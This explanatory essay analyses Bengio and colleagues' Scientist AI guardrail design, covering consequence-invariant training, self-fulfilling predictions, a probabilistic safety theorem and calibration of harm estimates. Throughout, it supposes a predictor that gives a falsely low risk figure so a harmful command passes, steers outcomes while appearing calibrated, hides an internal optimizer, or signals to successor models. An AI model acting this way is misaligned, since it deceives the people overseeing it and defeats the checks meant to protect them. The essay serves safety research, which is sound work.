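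Averaging can still miss an unlikely but disastrous explanation. If its probability is 0.001, there is a 90 percent chance that none of 100 samples will include it, and drawing more samples takes more computation. If the Explainer never proposes a certain kind of explanation, the system must rely on the predictor's quick answer, which may be least reliable in those cases.

### What changed from the 2025 design

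The 2025 design instead divides the work between a world model and an inference machine, a separate neural network that learns to answer questions largely from artificial cases generated by the world model's theories. For the server, a theory about how the backup job finds directories could generate thousands of cases with renamed folders and full disks. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing well takes a large network. The program AlphaGo became superhuman by training on games generated from the rules. Artificial cases can also include disasters that are rare in real data. But if the world model is overconfident, everything trained on its output will learn its errors.

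The paper suggests training the world model with generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with a probability proportional to a given score. Here the score comes from Bayes' rule, so the network would produce theories in proportion to their posterior probability. The paper compares the search to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter, because the network can get a theory's score only by trying that theory and may never come near some of the best ones. Supplying every theory that scientists have proposed would reduce this risk but not remove it. When the paper appeared, researchers had tried these methods only in particular domains, on theories short enough for a network far smaller than the leading AI systems.

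In the 2026 design, the posterior still averages over whole theories, but no network has to write them out. The Explainer proposes a few statements for each question, and the predictor gives their probabilities. The 2025 paper already distinguished "someone wrote X" from "X is true", but relied mainly on the inference machine to work out which other causes lay behind a text. The 2026 paper requires the distinction in every training record. It allows any training method whose objective is minimized only by the exact posterior. The search is still difficult, because an Explainer can miss the renamed directory just as a world model can miss a theory.

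### Whether facts will be the best explanation

The method requires that the theories with the most posterior weight explain what people say mainly by facts about the world. Bengio and colleagues assume this condition holds and call it factual latent dominance. They argue informally that beliefs usually have causes in the world and that one fact can account for many statements at once.

A theory can gain a lot by explaining many reports with a single event. Suppose 20 employees all report that the second site flooded in May, and each would report a flood with probability 0.9 if it happened and 0.1 if it didn't. A theory that gives the flood a prior probability of 0.5 assigns a probability of about 0.06 to all 20 reports. A theory that treats each report as a separate coin toss assigns them about one in a million. The first probability is about 64,000 times the second, which is enough to offset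 15 extra bits in the flood theory's description.

However, a rumour of a flood would explain the 20 reports equally well. The calculation favours a common cause, but that cause need not be a real flood. Bengio and colleagues reply that facts constrain one another in a way that statements do not, so a real flood should also show up in sensor readings, repair bills and failed connections. This argument is persuasive where such evidence exists, but much weaker where everybody relies on the same source or has the same reason to mislead, as when a supplier's whole sales team vouches for its backup product. To test the premise, the paper proposes checking whether facts play a central part in the Explainer's output.

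### Whether the words will keep their meaning

Training could also make a hidden statement mean something other than what its words mean to people. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout the equation for Dana's message gives 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3, which is still 0.26. The predictor can therefore predict the message equally well whichever value of C means that the invoices are on the second site.

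Other records have to settle what C means. Its words also occur in measurements, paraphrases and translations, and in statements that imply or contradict C. A complete reversal of its meaning would contradict the first recorded restore test. Bengio and colleagues argue that any hidden meaning would make the theory longer and fit this evidence less well. They treat that conclusion as a premise that developers have to test. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hard, Bengio named this drift in meaning. He has arguments against it but cannot completely rule it out.

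The 2026 paper lists several tests, which might look like this for the invoices.

| Test | Statements to compare | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The second site has all the invoices" and "No invoice is missing from the second site" | Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 |
| Contradiction | "The second site has all the invoices" and "The second site lacks some invoices" | Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, which add up to more than one |
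| Entailment | "The second site has all the invoices" and "The second site has the May invoices" | Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, although the first statement implies the second |
| Paired query | "The second site has all the invoices" and "Dana would write that the second site has all the invoices" | Equal probabilities for this pair and for every similar one |

A more gradual drift could pass nearly all of these tests. For example, C might come to mean "the administrators believe that the second site has all the invoices". What administrators believe is mostly consistent, so the answers would still pass the paraphrase, contradiction and entailment tests. They would also differ from predictions of what Dana would write, since people do not write down everything they believe. The two meanings would give different answers only when the administrators are wrong, much as occurred and recorded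 harm differ only when someone makes a mistake. Detecting this drift would require cases in which the administrators were confident but a restore test later proved them wrong. Bengio also suggests checking the hidden statements against how an ordinary language model interprets them. That could catch a large change in meaning, but it might miss this one because the ordinary model learned from the same kind of human text.

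### Subjects with few measurements

Someone can check a claim about a backup by attempting a restore, but most subjects people write about have few direct measurements or none. Bengio and colleagues expect the factual mode to carry over to these subjects for two reasons. First, every claim in the data comes with a hidden variable for its truth, so the predictor is trained in the factual mode on every subject in the data. Second, language is compositional, so a predictor that has learned what "is true" adds to a statement about disks can apply it to a statement about motives. They describe both as premises that need empirical support.

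One proposed test checks whether the predictor reports the truth about subjects that appear in its training data mostly as people's claims. Developers could, for instance, remove every measurement of river levels from the data, keep what people wrote about floods, and compare the predictor's answers about river levels with the removed measurements. Accurate answers would be some evidence that the predictor is also accurate on other measurable subjects. They would be weaker evidence of its accuracy about intentions, because there are no measurements of intentions to hold back.

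The 2026 paper classes intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable and accepts that one can generally only infer their probability. Its accuracy argument still applies in a limited form, because whether the posterior probability of "the agent wants to hide the deletion" is below 0.1 is a mathematical question that the predictor should answer correctly with enough computation. But if the posterior is wrong about an intention, later observations may never expose the error. Defining H as an outcome avoids asking about motives directly, but forecasts of outcomes often depend on them. If a contractor holds the only other copy of the invoices, the risk of deleting the directory depends on whether the contractor intends to return it.

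A network might also work something out internally without ever stating it. Getting a system to report such knowledge is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, the "ELK" in the title of Bengio's talk. Bengio does not claim to solve it, but he argues that with enough data and computation the predictor's confident answers would be trustworthy, and that any knowledge it failed to report would appear as uncertainty, which a cautious guardrail would treat as a reason to block. The 2026 paper acknowledges that internal representations that cannot be put into words could still hold beliefs the Explainer never reveals.

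### Experiments

There appear to be no published experiments on contextualization or the Explainer. The 2026 paper reports none and leaves empirical tests of its assumptions to future work. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed one experimental study, which addressed a different question. In that study, language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when someone had masked their internal activations or added noise to them, often with perfect accuracy.

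The nearest related experiment, in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), uses ordinary next-word prediction to examine how a network might come to represent truth because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements. The experimenters train small networks, with one to three attention layers, on pairs of statements that each link a subject to an attribute. Both attributes are correct with a probability that the experimenters vary, and otherwise both are random. They test whether the network infers if the first statement is true and uses that to predict the second. To check whether this information is present inside the network, they use a linear classifier trained and tested on equal numbers of true and false examples.

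This resembles the proposed use of hidden truth variables, since in both cases knowing whether one statement is true helps to predict another. The setting is much easier, though, because truth in the first statement perfectly predicts truth in the second, and there are no speakers with motives or reputations. It also shows why imitation is a problem. A network can represent the truth internally and still give a false continuation a high probability, because a false first statement is always followed by another falsehood.

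Developers could test contextualization directly without training a predictor from scratch. Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective could provide evidence about the method. To separate the effect of the data from the effect of the objective, developers could train a second copy with the same objective on the same text, but with every claim entered as a fact. They could then compare the probabilities that the two copies assign to widely repeated claims that later measurements refuted.

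## Keeping the predictor from acquiring goals

A predictor with its own goals could defeat the guardrail with a single false estimate. Suppose the predictor on the server has come to favour outcomes that give it more computing time, and the agent proposes a command to stop the backup job, which would free processors. The honest estimate of the probability of H, the permanent loss of data, is 0.38. If the predictor returns 0.005 instead, the scaffold allows the command because it has no other estimate to compare this one with. The predictor could answer honestly about every other command, so people could not detect the problem from its past record.

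Bengio and colleagues call a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Scientist AI* why they expect to be able to train one. Training begins with a random network, which has no goals because pursuing one in a complicated world takes many coordinated choices that are unlikely to arise by chance. Training aims for the Bayesian posterior, which also has no goals because the prior and the data determine every answer. The difficulty is keeping the network from acquiring goals during training.

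### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can affect the event it is about, which researchers call performative prediction. Suppose the company asks for the probability that the supplier running its second site will go bankrupt this year, and the supplier's other customers see the answer. If the answer is 0.30, most customers stay and the true risk is 0.30. If it is 0.98, customers leave and the true risk becomes 0.98. Either answer would be accurate once customers had acted on it.

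Suppose developers keep whichever predictor makes the smallest errors after deployment. The expected squared error is 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21, for the first answer and 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02, for the second. The developers would therefore keep the predictor that ruins the supplier, even though they never intended a bankruptcy. Near-certain events are easier to predict, so selecting for accuracy after deployment also selects for predictors that make the world more predictable.

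The guardrail's own estimates are less exposed to this effect. They concern what happens if the command runs, so a veto does not make them false. But they can still change the outcome if people read them. For example, an administrator who sees an estimate of 0.38 may make another copy of the directory before approving the deletion.

### What consequence-invariant training rules out

Consequence-invariant training never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its deployed answers. In Bengio and colleagues' design, developers fix the dataset before a training run starts, and the objective measures only how far the predictor's answers are from the posterior given those data. If a supplier later goes bankrupt, for example, developers may add that fact to the data for a later run as an ordinary record, but it does not affect the current run.

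Bengio adds in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that expected effects are as much of a problem as actual ones. A network could work out that biased answers would persuade engineers to give it more computing power, which would reduce its later errors. Training must not reward such a plan even if the network never carries it out.

The same rule applies when developers choose among the versions saved during a training run, so they have to choose by performance on fixed data. If they instead keep the version whose users reported the fewest incidents, even as ordinary quality control, they select for the effects of its answers. They might then pick a version whose answers discouraged people from reporting.

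None of this stops the predictor from learning to forecast consequences, which a guardrail has to do. Training may penalize a forecast for differing from the posterior but not for leading to a bad outcome. One way to keep these apart is to split the objective, $J$, into two parts:

$$J(Q) = J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}}; D) + J_{\text{future}}\big(Q_{\text{future}};\, \text{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})\big).$$

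The first part fits the predictor's beliefs about the past to the data $D$. The second part extends those beliefs to the future. The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes training treat the beliefs about the past as constants in the second part, so forecast errors cannot change them. The predictor's belief about whether the backup job failed in April then depends only on evidence, not on which answer would lead to more convenient forecasts. Bengio and colleagues have not yet analysed whether this construction satisfies their formal condition.

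The predictor also has to treat a deployed answer as an intervention, meaning a value that something outside the model has set. Suppose an outsider learns that the predictor has announced 0.98 for the supplier's bankruptcy. The outsider would take this as evidence that the supplier's accounts looked bad. When the predictor considers announcing 0.98, however, it should not change its beliefs about the accounts, because the announcement cannot affect them. It should change only its forecast of how customers will react. In symbols, it answers questions of the form

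$$Q\big(y \mid x,\, \text{do}(\tilde{Q} = q)\big),$$

where $\tilde{Q}$ is the answer that the scaffold releases and "do" marks the intervention. Developers could teach this with toy cases in which announcements affect outcomes, and no training signal may pass back through the released answer.

These rules, together with the lack of memory between questions, prevent training from directly rewarding a goal. An indirect route remains, because a predictor's answers influence what people write, which becomes data for the next training run. A predictor could therefore pass information to its successor. Bengio and colleagues reply that no run rewards attempts to shape later data. That is true of each run, but developers who replace the predictor after every bad month are selecting predictors by their consequences over a series of runs, which a guarantee about a single run does not cover.

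### Choosing among self-fulfilling answers

An honest answer should still be correct after its release. Bengio and colleagues express this as a consistency condition:

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\, \text{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big).$$

In the supplier example, both 0.30 and 0.98 are consistent answers. In other cases no answer is consistent, for example when customers rush to rescue any supplier they believe is in trouble. Under the proposal, the scaffold must choose the answer using written criteria that people can audit. It might choose the consistent answer with the lower predicted probability of H or, if there is none, the answer closest to being consistent.

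Fornasiere and colleagues would train the predictor on hypothetical questions about many different answers it could give, such as how likely the bankruptcy would be if it answered 0.98. They say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem. When several answers are consistent, they suggest choosing one without regard to its consequences, for instance the one that commits least about the future.

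An older idea is to ask how likely the event would be if nobody ever saw the answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this premise becomes false once someone reads the answer, so the answer no longer describes the actual situation if the reader's beliefs affect the outcome. Heitzig also sees a danger in any rule for choosing among consistent answers, meaning those that would be accurate once announced, because a capable system might learn to exploit the rule. In the paper's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each become accurate if announced. The system's choice among them would therefore determine her company's chance of success.

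Heitzig's solution is to report a set of probabilities. Write $f(K)$ for the probability of success after the system announces the set $K$. The set has to satisfy

$$K = \{\, f(K') : K' \subseteq K \,\}.$$

Whichever part of the answer the founder adopts, the resulting probability is in the set, and the set contains no other probabilities. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that a smallest such set exists, and the system always reports that one, which leaves it no choice of answer. For simple questions, and under a mild assumption, a version of the method gives an interval from the probability with no announcement to the value that the founder would reach by asking repeatedly, each time taking the last answer into account.

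If the startup's chance without an announcement is 0.3, and repeated asking brings it down to 0.1, the answer is the interval from 0.1 to 0.3. This leaves out 0.9, which would also come true if announced. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value, and here the interval would run from 0.1 to 0.9. A guardrail could compare the top of such an interval with its veto threshold. This would remove the predictor's choice between self-fulfilling values, but wide intervals would lead to more vetoes.

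### A random walk that predictions can steer

Accuracy alone does not show that a predictor lacks goals. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a counter that moves one step right or left at each moment. The probability that it moves right equals the probability the predictor announces, but is kept between 1/4 and 3/4. All predictions in that range are therefore exactly right, so a predictor could choose among them to steer the counter without losing accuracy.

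A predictor could use this to bring the counter to 10. It would predict a step to the right with probability 3/4 whenever the counter is below 10, and with probability 1/4 whenever it is above. On average, the counter would move half a step closer to 10 each time. The predictor would be perfectly calibrated throughout, so comparing its forecasts with the results could not reveal that it was steering the counter.

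The formal version of consequence-invariance rules this predictor out by a symmetry. Take a shuffle, $\sigma$, that rearranges possible futures but leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if every such shuffle leaves its answers unchanged:

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x).$$

For the counter, one shuffle swaps left and right. It preserves the prior because the random numbers behind the steps are symmetric and the example gives every possible released prediction the same prior probability. If $b(z)$ is the amount by which the predicted probability of a step to the right exceeds 1/2 when the counter is at $z$, the symmetry requires $b(-z) = -b(z)$, so any bias to the right at 5 requires an equal bias to the left at −5.

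| Predictor | Push at −5 | Push at 5 | Does the symmetry allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 1/2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Steers towards 10 | 1/4 right | 1/4 right | No |
| Steers towards 0 | 1/4 right | 1/4 left | Yes |
| Steers towards 10 or −10, whichever is nearer | 1/4 left | 1/4 right | Yes |

The last two predictors steer as strongly as the second, but towards targets that stay the same when the counter's sign is flipped. The symmetry would therefore give no protection if H were the event that the counter reaches either 10 or −10. More symmetries rule out more targets. In a second example, the counter moves around a ring from a starting position chosen uniformly at random. Rotating the ring is now a permitted shuffle, so a consequence-invariant predictor cannot favour any particular position.

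The exact posterior always passes. The past determines the data, so a shuffle leaves them alone, and it does not change any prior probability either. Hence

$$P(\sigma y \mid \sigma x, D) = \frac{P(\sigma y, \sigma x, D)}{P(\sigma x, D)} = \frac{P(y, x, D)}{P(x, D)} = P(y \mid x, D).$$

A real network will almost certainly fail the condition because its errors will not be perfectly symmetric. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the condition to the training process, which must treat a predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike. They concede that the condition is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

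How much this protects a server is unclear. Swapping "the records are lost" with "the records are safe" is a permitted shuffle only if it leaves every probability unchanged. It rarely does, because one outcome is usually much more likely than the other. The symmetry removes arbitrary preferences among futures that the prior and the past do not distinguish. The strength of the protection depends on how many shuffles turn the harm into a different event that people can describe in words, and the paper does not analyse this.

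### A bound on dangerous predictors

The main safety result, Theorem 5.26, concerns what training is likely to produce. In the theorem, a predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, compared with always abstaining, by more than $A_{\text{safe}}$, a limit that people set for the whole deployment. The probabilities in this comparison come from the posterior.

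The argument sorts predictors into bands by their loss, the value of the objective that training tries to reduce. Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior overall, though they may be wrong about different things. Two quantities then give the bound:

- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks are random, before training.
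- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within any band.

If such a limit exists, the theorem bounds the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor at any step $t$:

$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of dangerous predictors and $\nu_t$ gives the probability of each possible result of training at step $t$. The table shows how this works with invented figures.

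| Loss band | Chance that the trained predictor is in the band | Dangerous fraction before training | Factor | Dangerous fraction after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.90 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Middle | 0.09 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| High | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |

Multiplying the second column by the last and adding up gives a probability of about 4.7 × 10⁻⁷. The theorem uses the worst fraction, 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the worst factor, 50, and gives a limit of 10⁻⁶. The proof does the same in general. It splits the probability by band, $B$, and then replaces each fraction with its upper limit:

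$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A}) = \sum_B \nu_t(B)\,\nu_t(\mathcal{A} \mid B) \le \sum_B \nu_t(B)\, C_{\text{bad}}\,\nu_0(\mathcal{A} \mid B) \le C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}} \sum_B \nu_t(B).$$

The last sum is 1 because every predictor is in some band.

The theorem is therefore simple algebra if we assume that training increases the dangerous fraction by a limited factor. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is 10⁻⁸ but training multiplies the dangerous fraction by 10⁸, the bound is 1 and rules out nothing. The size of the bound depends on both numbers, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either one directly in practice.

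Their case for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ rests on consequence-invariance. If training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its predictions, it has no direct signal favouring dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident if something that does influence training, such as the size of the gradients, happened to be correlated with danger. Consequence-invariance is therefore a good reason not to expect training to select for dangerous predictors directly, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much training might favour them by accident.

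The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ also needs care, because $R_{\text{shell}}$ covers every band, including those with low loss. The random networks in those bands are the astronomically rare ones that predict well without training, and few people have firm intuitions about what they would do. It is easier to believe that a typical random network could not carry out a harmful plan, since it can hardly do anything.

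The same paper has a weaker result that does not depend on the assumption about enrichment. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses the exact posterior. This result does not cover predictors that developers deploy before training brings them close to the posterior.

### Ten thousand coordinated mistakes

Bengio uses the board game Go to explain why dangerous predictors are rare. If only one move in 100 is good enough at each turn and a game takes about 100 moves, a player who moves at random beats a reasonable opponent with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. A predictor that pursued a difficult goal by biasing its predictions would likewise need a long series of well-chosen answers.

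The 2026 paper applies the same reasoning to its example of the mental-health chatbot. Suppose the harm requires the guardrail to pass 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users, which makes 10,000 mistakes. If 1 percent of the predictors in a band make any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that make all of them is

$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

Almost all of this tiny number comes from the assumption of independence. A neural network uses the same weights to judge every reply, so one misconception can affect thousands of answers. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 has learned that warm, flattering replies are harmless, and that all the dangerous replies are of this kind. That predictor makes all 10,000 mistakes at once. The fraction of dangerous predictors is then

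$$0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 10^{-20{,}000} \approx 0.001.$$

Such a predictor has no goal or plan, but it meets the theorem's definition of dangerous because that definition depends only on effects. $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least 0.001, and if training made the misconception 50 times as common, the bound would be at least 0.05. Training might well do this if the misconception were an easy shortcut that is right about most replies.

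Bengio and colleagues point out that the 1 percent figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence, since $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the actual fraction with the whole pattern of errors. The example therefore provides no evidence about how large that fraction is.

An appendix offers a geometric argument instead. Picture each predictor in a band as a point at a fixed distance from the posterior, with $d$ directions in which it can be wrong. Only $m$ of these directions matter for the harm. If the points are spread evenly, the harmful directions account for a share $m/d$ of the total squared error on average. The probability that they account for a larger share, $v$, is at most

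$$\exp\left[-\frac{d}{2}\left(v \ln\frac{v}{m/d} + (1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-m/d}\right)\right].$$

When 10,000 of a million directions matter, the average share is 1 percent. If the harm requires a share of 5 percent, the probability of reaching it is below 10⁻⁸⁹⁰⁰. The full bound then allows for uneven starting points, the number of different error patterns that could cause the harm, and enrichment during training.

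This argument assumes that errors are evenly spread instead of independent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection can collapse if predictors can vary widely in the direction of the harmful errors with little increase in loss. The belief that flattering replies are harmless could be such an error, because it is wrong only about the few replies that do damage, so it would add little to the loss.

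They propose a way to test their claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small. Developers would train many predictors from independent random starts, sort them by loss, and have attackers search each narrow band of loss for dangerous ones. Finding many in one band would refute the claim. A second test would check whether anything visible to the training process, such as gradients, predicts which of two equally accurate predictors is more dangerous. If so, training could be raising the share of dangerous predictors.

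Passing these tests would prove much less than failing them, as Bengio and colleagues also say. If none of 3,000 predictors drawn at random from a band were dangerous, one could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the dangerous fraction of that band is below 0.001. Supporting a limit of one in a million would take about 3 million predictors. No amount of sampling could confirm a figure like 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, so such a claim has to rest on an argument about how errors are related.

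### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem concerns misalignment that arises within the predictor, so it leaves out honest mistakes, human misuse and agents that developers build on top of the predictor. It also covers only a single predictor, so it does not show that several would stay safe when they interact. Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has designed the prior or selected the data so that honest inference leads to harm.

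In its announcement of the paper, LawZero (2026) described the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It also said that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. But Theorem 5.26 gives the same limit for accurate and inaccurate predictors, so it does not show that making a predictor more accurate makes it safer. Only the weaker result about unlimited computation directly links accuracy to safety.

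### Whether a strong predictor can lack goals

A predictor that can judge advanced agents will probably form hypotheses about itself. Its data describe AI systems, including guardrails, and a network that has learned how deceptive agents behave could apply this to its own situation. This was a fair objection to the 2025 design, which aimed for a system with no awareness of its situation. The 2026 design no longer depends on that lack of awareness, since the predictor has to forecast the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues claim only that forecasting an effect differs from choosing an answer to cause it.

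Critics reply that predictors and agents are harder to separate than they seem. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player once someone always plays its top-rated move, even though the program itself hasn't changed. Planning also helps with prediction, especially when predicting people who plan. Training a network to predict accurately might therefore produce one that plans internally, and some of that planning could come to serve the network's own goals.

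The best answer to this is that agency comes in degrees and training affects the degree. A system that acts many times a second and is rewarded for a company's share price over several years almost has to become an agent. Training pushes a predictor toward agency far less if it corrects only the predictor's answers to fixed questions. This supports the proposal as a way to reduce the risk, but it does not show that the remaining risk is negligible, particularly if a predictor needs much more training to match an agent's abilities.

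Gaps in the data could also let a predictor pursue a goal. If several models of the world fit the data equally well, a clever system might answer according to whichever one served its goal. The exact posterior prevents this because it averages over all the models with fixed weights. A trained network only approximates that average, and the larger its errors, the more it could still choose answers this way.

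#### Hidden optimizers and unspoken knowledge

The most worrying case is a network with a hidden optimizer, a process that pursues a goal while the network gives sensible explanations and distorts only the answers that matter. This is a form of the latent-knowledge problem, since the network would have information about a danger that its answers leave out. Bengio replies that unreported knowledge would appear as uncertainty, but this holds only in the limit of infinite data and computation.

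A network that falls short of that limit could still give a confident false answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that either its goal must appear in the statements its Explainer proposes, where people can find it, or its answers to questions about harm must contain a consistent pattern of errors. Such a pattern raises the loss, and they expect predictors with it to be rare in every band.

But the penalty for such errors may be very small. Suppose 1 percent of the training questions are about harm, and the network answers one in a million of those dishonestly. Only one in 100 million of all its answers would then be dishonest, so even a heavy penalty on each would hardly change the total loss. Training would put little pressure on the network to lose this behaviour, although it wouldn't encourage it either. The argument therefore still depends on how rare such networks are to begin with.

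Fornasiere and colleagues allow the component that proposes explanations to produce misleading or self-serving arguments, provided that a neutral predictor evaluates them, much as a careful judge can use a biased lawyer's arguments. Less of the system then has to be free of goals.

#### A predictor that does not see itself or act

Some critics expect a predictor that does not account for its own existence to give wrong answers. Its computers use electricity, its developers spend money, and people act on what it tells them, so a world without it differs from the real one. This is a good objection to having the predictor estimate what would happen if nobody saw its answer, and it is close to Heitzig's objection. It is weaker against the 2026 design, which includes released answers among the causes of future events. It is still difficult to make the predictor accurate about the effects of answers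 it has never given, for which there may be no data.

*Consequence-invariance* also prevents the predictor from running experiments to improve itself. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* presents this as a fundamental weakness, because correlations alone cannot show what causes what. If servers with full disks lose more data, the full disks may cause the losses, or poor maintenance may cause both. A system that can act could test this by filling a disk and checking whether data is lost.

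The predictor can still learn from experiments that other people have recorded, and from general knowledge, such as that causes come before their effects. Where that is not enough, Fornasiere and colleagues want it to average over the competing explanations without trying to determine which is correct. This is acceptable for a guardrail, because unresolved uncertainty about a harm leads to a higher risk estimate than false confidence in safety would. Leaving the explanations unresolved would be a more serious handicap in scientific research.

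#### Goals that enter through the scaffold

A predictor with no goals of its own can still be part of a system that has them. Suppose a scaffold generates a million plans for cutting storage costs, asks the predictor how likely each one is to succeed, and carries out the one rated most likely. The system as a whole skillfully pursues lower costs. The same post on Scientist AI gives a less obvious case, in which someone asks how to cure cancer and the answer includes building an AI agent to do the work. Here the person who reads the answer carries out the plan, so no scaffold has to be programmed to act.

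Bengio and colleagues rely on the auditable scaffold to keep such goals visible, and on the guardrail to check the output. Learned components that choose which database to search or which tool to use should count as successful only if they make the current prediction more accurate, not if they change the world. For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest allowing only factual questions and barring questions about what an agent would do. Another copy of the predictor would filter out questions whose answers are likely to cause serious harm.

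These measures make the goals easier to find than goals hidden in a network's weights, but the goals can still be unsafe because anyone who controls the scaffold can change its criteria.

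## Checking whether the harm estimates are calibrated

A predictor with no goals can still underestimate a risk. Suppose the agent on the server proposes to delete a directory that nobody has changed for four months. The company believes the second site keeps a copy of everything, but the site erases copies after 90 days. The true probability of H, the permanent loss of data, is 0.9. The predictor's estimate is below the veto threshold C of 0.01, so the guardrail allows the deletion.

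### Three sources of error

The estimate can be too low for three reasons. First, the predictor may not consider the theory that copies expire, so no data can give it weight. Second, the theory may have little support because nobody has tried to restore an old directory. Third, the posterior may give the theory reasonable weight, but the neural network may compute that posterior badly, perhaps because almost every deletion in its training data was harmless. The figures below assume a risk of 0.9 if copies expire and 0.001 if they don't.

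| Error | Posterior of the expiry theory | Exact average | Predictor's answer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true theory is missing | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | Add the theory |
| The data are too few | 0.005 | 0.0055 | 0.0055 | Collect data or use a more cautious rule |
| The network approximates badly | 0.05 | 0.046 | 0.004 | Train the network further |

The strong bound in the Bayesian oracle paper covers only the error caused by too little data. If α is 0.005 or lower, the credible set includes the expiry theory, so the cautious estimate is 0.9 and the guardrail blocks the deletion. The proof excludes the other two errors by assuming that the true theory has a prior above zero and that the posteriors are exact.

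The safety theorem in the 2026 paper instead takes the posterior as given and compares the trained network with it. It therefore concerns errors in approximating the posterior, mainly cases where many coordinated errors allow a harm. Bengio and colleagues exclude uncoordinated errors caused by too little data or computation. Developers cannot simply combine the two results to get broader coverage, because the strong bound requires the most pessimistic plausible theory, while the 2026 guardrail uses an average.

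### Epistemic caution

Bengio and colleagues also argue that confident errors become rare with enough training, a property they call epistemic caution. A confident error is an estimate close to 0 or 1 when the posterior is clearly less certain. For a tolerance ρ, the predictor $Q$ is confidently too low about harm if

$$Q(H \mid x) < \frac{\rho}{2} \quad \text{while} \quad P(H \mid x, D) > \rho.$$

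If ρ is 0.02, an error is a case where the predictor estimates the risk at below 0.01 but the posterior risk is above 0.02. Epistemic caution requires the share of deployment queries with such errors to approach zero as training continues, for every value of ρ.

The proof is a single step from the assumption that training brings the predictor arbitrarily close to the posterior on all but a vanishing share of queries. A confident error requires a gap of more than ρ/2 between the prediction and the posterior, so the share of confident errors must also vanish. The result is little more than the assumption restated in a form that suits a guardrail. It also doesn't show how fast the share vanishes, so developers cannot use it to work out how much training is enough.

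A predictor can have a low error rate and still be wrong about every dangerous action. Suppose a guardrail's predictor answers a million queries a month, 100 of which concern dangerous actions. If it confidently passes all 100 and gets everything else right, it makes confident errors on 0.01 percent of its queries. Developers who had shown that this share was below 0.1 percent would have no reason to reject the predictor. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare queries, and they compare this to an established scientific theory that fails when someone tests it under new conditions.

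They recommend a safety margin, but it has the same limitation. If the predictor stays within the margin on 99.9 percent of queries and the guardrail handles 10,000 a day, about ten a day fall outside it, and those errors could be any size. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding a separate estimator of the predictor's error so that the guardrail could be stricter where the predictor is less reliable, but that estimator would also need to be calibrated.

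The definition also holds the mix of deployment queries constant while training continues. An agent that adapts to each new version of the predictor changes that mix, and may shift it towards the queries that the new version gets wrong. The definition also compares the predictor with the posterior, so it does not count a confident mistake that they share. In the second row of the table, both estimate the risk at 0.0055, so the predictor has made no error under this definition even though the true risk is 0.9.

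### Whether the true theory is among those considered

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a 2026 note on the forum LessWrong, argues that the assumption behind the strong bound is as hard to check as safety itself. Applying the bound requires verifying that one of the theories under consideration describes the world correctly, in all the detail that matters for harm. For a system that works in many unpredictable settings, this amounts to checking that its model of the world is adequate, but the bound was supposed to make an adequate model unnecessary. The note adds that the bound guarantees nothing if the assumption fails, although it describes this as unfinished work rather than a refutation.

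One reply relies on a very expressive language of theories. The set of all computer programs includes a correct theory of any process that some program can simulate, and nobody has to know which program is the correct one. The note is therefore wrong to treat including the true theory as equivalent to identifying it, since including it is much easier.

This reply works better for the mathematics than for a deployed predictor, where the objection is largely right. In a language that can express everything, each theory has a tiny prior, so α has to be tiny too and the guardrail blocks many actions. Even if the language can express the expiry rule, a neural network may not take it into account. Developers could test for this by querying the network about the rule, but only if they already suspect that copies expire.

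Another reply is that the closest available theory can stand in for the true one. In the Bayesian oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data, the posterior converges on the theories with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. This fallback applies only to independent data, and it offers less protection than it seems to, because relative entropy measures how well a theory predicts overall, and a rare disaster contributes very little to that.

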